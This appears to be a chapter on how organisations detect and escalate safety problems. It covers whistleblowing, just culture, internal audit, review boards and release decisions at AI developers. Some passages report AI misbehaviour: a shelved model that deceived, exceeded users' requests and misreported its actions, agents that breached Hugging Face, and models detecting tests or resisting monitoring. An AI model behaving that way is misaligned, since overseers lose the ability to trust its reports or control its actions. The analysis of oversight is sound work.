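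Edmondson introduced a measure of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors and raise problems without punishment or humiliation, in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Members of 51 teams at an American furniture maker rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Teams with higher scores sought more feedback and discussed their errors more, and people outside the teams who received their work rated their performance higher. These behaviours statistically accounted for the link between psychological safety and performance. Because the survey measured everything at about the same time, success may also have made the teams feel safer.

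In the rule, psychological safety mainly lowers *c*. A team can discuss its mistakes freely and still stop reporting them to managers who never respond.

### When more reports are good news

The hospital study makes it harder to judge a firm by its number of reports. Suppose a firm has 100 flaws in its systems and staff report 30 of them. A year later it has 80 flaws and staff report 48. The firm has fewer flaws but more reports, because staff now report 60% of flaws instead of 30%. An executive who judges teams by their report counts would conclude that safety had got worse, and might discourage the reporting that was improving it.

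Internal auditors can tell the two situations apart by inspecting a random sample of systems themselves. If they find 40 flaws and staff had already reported 12 of them, staff are reporting about 30% of flaws. If staff had reported 24 of 40 in the next year's sample, that share has doubled to 60%. Dividing the number of reports by the share gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, which is 100 in the first year (30 ÷ 0.3) and 80 in the second (48 ÷ 0.6). But this method will usually overstate the share and understate the total, because auditors and staff both tend to notice the obvious flaws.

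### Just culture and the aviation reporting system

If a firm punishes people who report their own mistakes, others will hide theirs, but if it forgives everything, it can no longer punish recklessness. The usual compromise is called a just culture. David Marx, who developed the idea for hospitals, recommended consoling people who make a simple slip, coaching those who have drifted into a risky shortcut, and disciplining those who knowingly take an unjustifiable risk. For cases in between, James Reason suggested asking whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent the next error.

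Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, objected that this puts too much weight on the categories. People judge the same act differently once they know how it ended, and calling it "reckless" is itself a judgement. Dekker argued that reporting depends more on who makes that judgement and whether staff trust them.

American aviation dealt with this problem by giving the reports to an agency with no power to punish anyone. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.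 NASA took over collecting the reports the next year and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA descriptions of what went wrong, with their names on a detachable strip. Analysts read each report and may phone the sender for details. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. They then return the strip to the sender, remove other identifying details, and add the report to a database that anyone can search. NASA's reporting system has received more than two million reports.

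The FAA does not allow its inspectors to use these reports against their authors, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also offers a limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
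- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The stamped strip is the proof. For a pilot who has just strayed from an assigned altitude, filing the report is a form of insurance, so *c* is negative. This probably explains a good part of the volume of reports. It also biases the database towards events that could get someone into trouble. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the counts to work out how often such events happen.

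NASA can only warn those who are able to fix a problem. The system helps most with reporting, the second of the five steps from problem to repair, and leaves the later steps to the FAA, airlines and manufacturers.

### Millstone and the nuclear regulator's policy

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to make plant owners responsible for both causes of silence. The most important case was the Millstone plant in Connecticut, owned by Northeast Utilities. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer there, realised that the plant was routinely moving all the fuel from one reactor into a storage pool during refuelling, which its licence did not allow for. He pressed managers about it for well over a year and petitioned the NRC in 1995. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors had shut down.

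An NRC review later that year found that Millstone's management had not tolerated dissent for several years. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent body to oversee it. One reactor stayed shut until mid-1998 and another until 1999, and the oldest never ran again. Management's failure to listen to staff contributed to these long shutdowns, but the reactors also had many technical problems to correct before they could restart.

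In May 1996 the NRC asked every nuclear employer, in a policy statement already in preparation before the *Time* story, to maintain a "safety conscious work environment". There, employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. The employer also reviews each concern promptly, prioritises it by importance, resolves it, and tells the person who raised it what happened. Removing the fear of retaliation lowers *c*, and handling concerns this way raises *p*. Many corporate whistleblowing policies cover only retaliation.

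The policy statement is not binding, but federal law and NRC regulations forbid retaliation. If the NRC believes that workers have become afraid to speak up, it can also send a public letter asking the company how it plans to respond. It sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2016 about control-room staff at the Watts Bar plant. A plant under the policy could still have this problem two decades after Millstone, but the regulator could raise it before an accident.

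### Boeing's reporting channels

A company can have many reporting channels and still leave its staff unsure about using them, as happened at Boeing. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress required the FAA to convene an expert panel on the company's safety culture and its delegated role in certifying its own aircraft. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. Its February 2024 report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

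The experts assessed Boeing against Reason's five parts of a safety culture (informed, reporting, just, flexible and learning). Boeing had adopted all five on paper, but the experts judged their implementation "inadequate and confusing" and found a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else. Some employees did not know which of several reporting systems to use, or when. Others doubted that the company would keep their reports confidential or protect them from retaliation.

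The panel also objected that managers could end up investigating concerns from within their own chain of command. A manager who decides an engineer's pay can punish the engineer for a report, and has a reason to reject it if the repair would disrupt the manager's own schedule. An auditor therefore learns very little from the existence of a hotline, and would do better to pick 20 recent reports and ask who investigated each one, whether that person controlled the reporter's pay, and what the reporter heard back.

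In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing said that submissions to Speak Up, its main reporting channel, then rose more than 500% compared with the same period in 2023. Staff may have reported more because they had regained trust that managers would act, but the rise alone cannot show this, since the accident also made many of them look harder for defects and the company was urging everyone to report.

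### From exit agreements to published policies at AI firms

The best-documented deterrent at AI companies was the risk of losing money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down once the press reported the terms. In terms of the rule, the agreement made *c* a sum of money large enough to silence anyone who did not value a warning very highly.

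In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop terms that forbid criticism of the company over risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

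Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, said he was penalised for raising a security concern internally. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi quotes him as saying that he received "an official HR warning" for sharing a security memo with the board, and that when he was dismissed, he was told the memo was the reason he was not getting a second warning. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

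Companies have since put more protections for staff in writing. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. It gives staff several ways to report, including an anonymous hotline. It also forbids retaliation and confirms that confidentiality agreements do not stop anyone from reporting to a government agency. The same month, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. The update added a process for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

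These policies address the fear of retaliation more than the belief that reporting is futile. An engineer at either firm can read that retaliation is forbidden, but that gives them no basis for estimating *p*.

### Legal protection in late 2026

The law has moved in the direction that the 2024 letter asked for, though unevenly.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
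|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Cover breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Proposed in May 2025 |
| Protected concerns | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger |
| Main recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the firm | The firm's own channel, public authorities, the public in limited cases | Congress, the Justice Department, the employer |

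SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to disclose safety information and protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The threshold for danger is high. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee worried about a chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time would have to rely on other laws, unless the firm had also broken SB 53.

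SB 53 goes further in addressing the belief that reporting is futile. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and give officers and directors quarterly updates. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

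The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires firms with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports directly. The directive does not cover dangerous practices that break no EU law, a weakness identified in the 2024 letter.

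The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate with members of both parties, and his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back it. The bill would protect workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger is legal. According to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and recover double their lost pay. The tracker showed no movement in committee by June 2026.

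That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending it to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment gives the text its best chance of reaching a vote. They also point to whistleblower protections in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft. All of these were still proposals in August 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse.

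### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

A dispute at OpenAI shows that much can depend on matters that policies and laws don't settle. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when it investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

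Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking material for an article in *The Information* about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such models. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

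The three researchers each described a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that the reason was his communication with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and then failed to remove when she asked. According to the three researchers, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

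OpenAI disputes this version, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the three's recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

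Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, though an employer may have good reasons not to discuss individual staff in public, and the researchers have reputations to defend. If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI punished her for an honest mistake that she reported at once, and a just culture is supposed to prevent such punishment. If she committed repeated violations, as the company says, a just culture would allow it to discipline her.

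The effect on other employees depends more on what they can learn from the case than on who is right. When a firm dismisses someone for breaking a clear rule, others can protect themselves by following it, and their *c* barely changes. If they cannot tell which act led to the dismissal, anything similar looks risky, so *c* rises. With the earlier numbers, an engineer with *p* at 0.3 and *B* at 100 reports a problem when *c* is 20 but not when it is 35. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, and that the dismissals have left staff "guessing where the line is".

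SB 53, the EU directive and Grassley's bill protect reports to public authorities or within the firm, but none of them names a private evaluator such as METR as a recipient. A researcher who tells an evaluator more than the employer allows may therefore have no protection for that conversation, even if the employer invited the evaluator in.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do this without conceding anything about the dismissals. To find out whether the dismissals had discouraged anyone from reporting problems, it could repeat an anonymous staff survey from before October and check what share of the problems its auditors found had already been reported by staff.

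## Who receives a finding and who can stop a release

Most people who notice a flaw in an AI system lack the authority to order its repair. An escalation path is the set route by which a finding or concern reaches someone who has that authority. Before a launch, the path should end at a release gate, a point that a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions.

Suppose a tester at an AI company realises, two weeks before a launch, that the team measured a new model's hacking ability without the software tools a real attacker would give it. The score is probably too low, so the model may be more dangerous than the company thinks. Neither the tester nor the tester's manager can delay the launch. Whether anyone repeats the test depends on who hears about the problem next and what that person would lose from a delay.

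### The three lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors called "three lines of defence" until 2020. The first line is the teams that build and run the product. They are responsible for its risks, so in the example it was their job to run a sound test. The second line is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who advise the product teams and challenge them. One of them should have asked which tools the testers used. The third line is internal audit, whose staff take no part in building the product and check whether everyone else manages risk properly. They would ask why the specialists missed the problem and whether earlier models went through the same weak test.

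The head of internal audit, or chief audit executive, reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. Schuett (2023) explains why in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but most of them work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that estimate. In the example, the risk officer might report a hacking score below the danger threshold, and the audit executive would add that the testers had left out the tools.

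Reporting to the board also protects the auditors. If the chief executive could dismiss the head of audit or cut the audit budget, few auditors would write freely about the chief executive's decisions. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards therefore require the board to authorise the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive.

A second reporting route can get more findings to the top, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a finding must pass through three managers, each of whom passes on 84% of serious findings. About 59% then reach the top (0.84³), close to the 0.6 in the earlier five-step example. If auditors separately bring half of all serious findings to the board, about 80% arrive by at least one route (1 − 0.41 × 0.5). With the other steps unchanged, the firm would repair about 20% of its problems instead of 15%. This assumes that the two routes fail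 independently. If one executive can block a finding on both, the second route adds almost nothing.

Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto criticised the three-lines model in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements. They argued that banks with all three lines had still suffered large failures, partly because their risk specialists lacked independence and expertise, and proposed treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line.

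### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

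The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a different system for two years. They changed three things:

- **Selection:** the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- **Pay:** a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and in the second year it paid more to those whose readings were accurate.
- **Checking:** other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.

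Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests the system mattered more than the auditors' character.

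The plants also cut their emissions by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Accurate reports reduced pollution because they went to a regulator that could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. The worst polluters had the most to fear from such reports, and they made most of the cuts.

Duflo and colleagues changed selection, pay and checking together, so their experiment cannot cleanly separate the effects of the three. The auditors were also outsiders who measured physical quantities against fixed limits. An AI company could still copy much of the design. Its audit committee, rather than the product team, could choose and pay the people who test a model, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests. Repeating a test is less informative when the result depends on judgement, such as whether a model's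 answer was deceptive or merely wrong.

### Columbia and the 737 MAX

Safety staff who depend on the people they check may also fail by keeping quiet. During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but the mission's managers did not get them. The damage destroyed the shuttle as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

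The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that safety staff had attended the key meetings but had been passive. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work. Its manager was responsible for schedule and cost as well as safety, and could waive technical requirements. An engineer who disagreed with the programme therefore had no strong ally outside it.

The investigators recommended a separate technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. They also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

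NASA made changes along these lines, and a disagreement in June 2006 showed their effect. The agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely. Their independence did not give them a veto, but it got their objection to Griffin before the launch, and he had to accept the risk in his own name.

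The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own engineers to carry out checks on its behalf. At Boeing, these engineers represented the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries.

According to the House transportation committee's September 2020 report on the 737 MAX, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, activated by mistake. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four of the authorised engineers knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. MCAS later played a part in both 737 MAX crashes. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

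Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the engineers a manufacturer selects for this work and forbids their supervisors from interfering with it. Boeing also reorganised the unit. The expert panel that reviewed Boeing's safety culture in 2024 found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs. An AI company that places safety reviewers inside product teams would run the same risk.

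### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett argues that frontier AI developers need internal audit functions like those at listed companies. Going by public information, none of the developers seemed to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

Much of the argument concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, which Schuett thinks can mislead in four ways. A developer may never test for a certain capability. Laboratory results may not hold in the real world. The people who built the model may run the tests, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. The model may also detect a test and behave differently. Auditors could review how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

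Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all committed to pause if their safeguards fell short of what a model's capabilities required. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. An auditor who reads only the final sign-off would miss this incentive.

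Internal audit would also give directors information that does not come from the executives they supervise. Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Altman returned within days, and most of those directors left. Schuett does not claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome, and auditors could also have found that the directors were wrong. Auditors could also serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

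The first of three limits Schuett names is friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the work could have added weeks or months. Schuett considers such a delay worthwhile, but researchers and executives may resist auditors who cause one.

Capture is harder to deal with. An audit function can be independent on paper while senior managers influence it informally, for instance by providing documents slowly or making clear which findings they would welcome. Schuett recommends complementing internal audit with external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards. Founder-led companies may be especially prone to capture, because a director who owes their seat to the founder may not want to hear from the auditors.

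The benefits also depend on the auditors' skills. Few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett suggests hiring people from each field and training them in the other. An auditor without technical knowledge might have accepted the hacking score in the example, while an engineer without audit training might have noticed the missing tools but never asked why nobody else had.

The evidence behind the proposal comes from other industries, where studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That link may exist only because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett had no data from AI developers because none of them seemed to have an internal audit function.

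### Scope, staffing, frequency and access

Gomez and colleagues examine how a frontier AI developer could set up internal audit. In choosing its scope, they weigh how useful each level of audit is against the disruption it causes. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they can delay a launch and require engineers to repeat tests. They also do nothing to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. System-level audits mostly need ordinary security skills and interfere less with launches. However, an auditor can confirm that staff would notice a successful attack on a model's safeguards and still not know how often such attacks succeed. Auditing the model, the systems around it and the governance together costs the most, but auditors can then compare what the board believes with the test results.

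The choice of staffing involves a trade-off between secrecy, expertise and credibility.

| Staffing | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the systems, and secrets stay inside the firm | Outsiders may doubt the results, and suitable staff are scarce |
| Co-sourced (an in-house head with outside specialists) | Combines inside knowledge with outside skills | It may be unclear who is responsible for a finding |
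| Outsourced | Quick to set up, with experienced auditors | The firm must share more secrets, and the provider may also sell it other services |

Gomez and colleagues think a permanent in-house chief audit executive who can call on outside specialists gives the most flexibility. An engineer who joins the audit team should wait before auditing controls they helped design. Outside specialists can do a review without full access. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions rather than on the underlying evidence. This protects secrets, but the reviewers have to trust what the company tells them.

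In November 2026, OpenAI began something similar, a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The pilot differs from co-sourced internal audit, in which a chief audit executive sets the plan and reports to the board.

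Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. AI developers change much faster. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would leave roughly three releases between audits. Quarterly audits are rare in any industry because each one can take weeks of staff time. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest yearly governance audits, more frequent audits for the riskiest areas or after an incident, and automated checks on controls such as logging.

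They also recommend rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, for unexpected problems. Even a rapid review would take about half the time between two releases. The tester who found the flawed hacking test two weeks before launch could not wait for one. For urgent findings, a company needs someone in the second line who can hold the launch while others investigate.

Access presents a similar trade-off. Organisation charts and board minutes carry little security risk and show who is supposed to decide. Written procedures show how a control should work, and interviews and incident records show whether people follow it. Model weights and system logs provide the most direct evidence, but leaking them could be catastrophic. A company can limit the risk with secure rooms, monitored sessions and time limits, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini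 models. If a company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state that they can offer only limited assurance. Otherwise, a director could mistake a review of policies for a test of the controls.

### Review boards and legal privilege

Some organisations have a committee decide whether each system goes ahead. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. Eight of the interviewees' organisations had a review board, and five of those boards could decide whether a system went ahead.

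| Sector of the board | How it decides | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Majority vote | Volunteers |
| Health | Unanimous vote | Volunteers |
| Health | Co-chairs decide | Serve as part of their job |
| Finance (two boards) | Consensus | Serve as part of their job |
| Health | Advice only | Volunteers |
| Technology | Advice only | Volunteers |
| Government | Advice only | Volunteers |

All three boards whose members served as part of their job could stop a system, as could two of the five volunteer boards. Eight boards are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense, since an organisation that wants a board to reject systems has to give its members time to examine them. One interviewee said that volunteers were slow because their main jobs came first.

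A board with real power can be fast or slow. At one financial firm, a low-risk model was approved almost instantly, while a complex one took two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, the full process could last more than a year. Interviewees struggled to say whether their boards worked. Some counted reviews or approvals, which measures a board's activity but not whether it stops anything dangerous. One financial firm tracked overdue findings, which is a more useful measure of whether problems get fixed.

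Four organisations each had one person with the power to approve algorithms. Interviewees liked the speed and the clear responsibility, but worried about conflicts of interest, gaps in that person's knowledge and what would happen when they left.

One interviewee said that audit paperwork is useless when a company withholds it under legal privilege. Privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. To preserve it, a company may have its lawyers commission the audit and restrict who can read the results. The engineers who would have to fix the problem may then never see the finding.

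This is understandable, because a written list of known defects can be damaging in a lawsuit, and auditors may write more frankly if they expect the list to stay confidential. A single remark also can't show how common the practice is. But in American law, privilege protects communication with the lawyer, not the underlying facts, so a company can keep its lawyers' advice confidential and still send the engineers a plain description of the defect.

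### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The largest AI developers have review groups too, but the power to release a model mostly lies with senior executives.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, October 2024 version, replaced in 2026 | *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 |
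| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who can step in | Board of directors | Board of directors | Parent company, Alphabet |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

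Under the three lines model, the Safety Advisory Group belongs to the second line. It can disagree with the chief executive but cannot stop them. Other staff could notice such a disagreement because the framework lets them request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) left these decision rules in place and made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk under EU rules. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Accounts also differed that month on whether the team that prepares the evidence still existed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company said the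 team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation that moves the people who compile findings to other work can break an escalation path even if the written rules stay the same.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. Before deploying one, they had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer appointed that month, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he knew the technology well but was not independent of management. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this version of the policy and dropped its unilateral promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies the policy.

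The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, October 2026). A single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The directors the trust elects could in principle replace a chief executive who ignored serious findings, and public shareholders could not easily prevent it. Those directors would first have to learn of the findings, and a chief audit executive would give them a source other than management.

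Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable, when a model reaches a critical level of capability. An "appropriate" governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. The company has named several internal councils that can fill this role, including its AGI Safety Council. Spreading authority over several bodies brings in more expertise but makes it harder for an employee with an urgent concern to know whom to contact.

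### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

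The decision shows that internal test results can stop a release at a leading AI company, even weeks before the planned date. It also shows that a company can withhold a model because of how it behaves, and not only because of the harm it is able to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI released that model with stronger safeguards. Safeguards can make a dangerous skill harder to misuse, but they are less reassuring when the model misreports what it has done.

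Several circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had come out that same month, followed by two other new models (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so OpenAI had a current product to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) records the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also breached Hugging Face months before, so another incident would have been especially damaging. The company might decide differently if a rival were ahead and it had no other model ready.

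The case also does not establish how much power the safety staff had. Under the April 2025 rules, the final decision belonged to Altman or his delegate. The staff may have persuaded him on the evidence, or he may have had commercial reasons to agree with them. The difference would show only when safety staff recommended against a release that the chief executive badly wanted.

A check at public release also comes too late for some risks. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and still being tested. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release, with alignment tests at the internal stage. A company needs someone with the authority to stop a model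 at each of these stages.

One cancelled launch cannot show how often test results determine release decisions, because outsiders are more likely to hear about a cancelled model than about a warning that executives overruled. An internal auditor could find out by listing every release decision of the past year and recording the test results, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and what leadership did. If the group had recommended against three releases and leadership had stopped all three, that would be much stronger evidence than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra alone. If the group had never recommended against any other release, the auditor would need to find out whether the models had been safe or the group had been reluctant to object.

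## How leaders' priorities and pay affect the decision

A manager can accept that a finding is true and still decide not to act on it. Suppose the tester who noticed the flawed hacking test reports it to the product manager, who agrees that the result is unreliable. Repeating the test would delay the launch and cost the company $600,000 (all figures here are invented). It would also lower the chance of a $50 million incident by two percentage points, which is worth $1 million on average, so the company would gain from repeating the test.

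For the manager, though, a late launch means losing a $20,000 bonus. An incident might cost the manager $100,000 in pay and career prospects, but a two-percentage-point difference in its probability amounts to an expected loss of only $2,000. A manager who thought this way would launch on time despite believing the tester, and might be in another job before anything went wrong.

### When shipping pays better than repair

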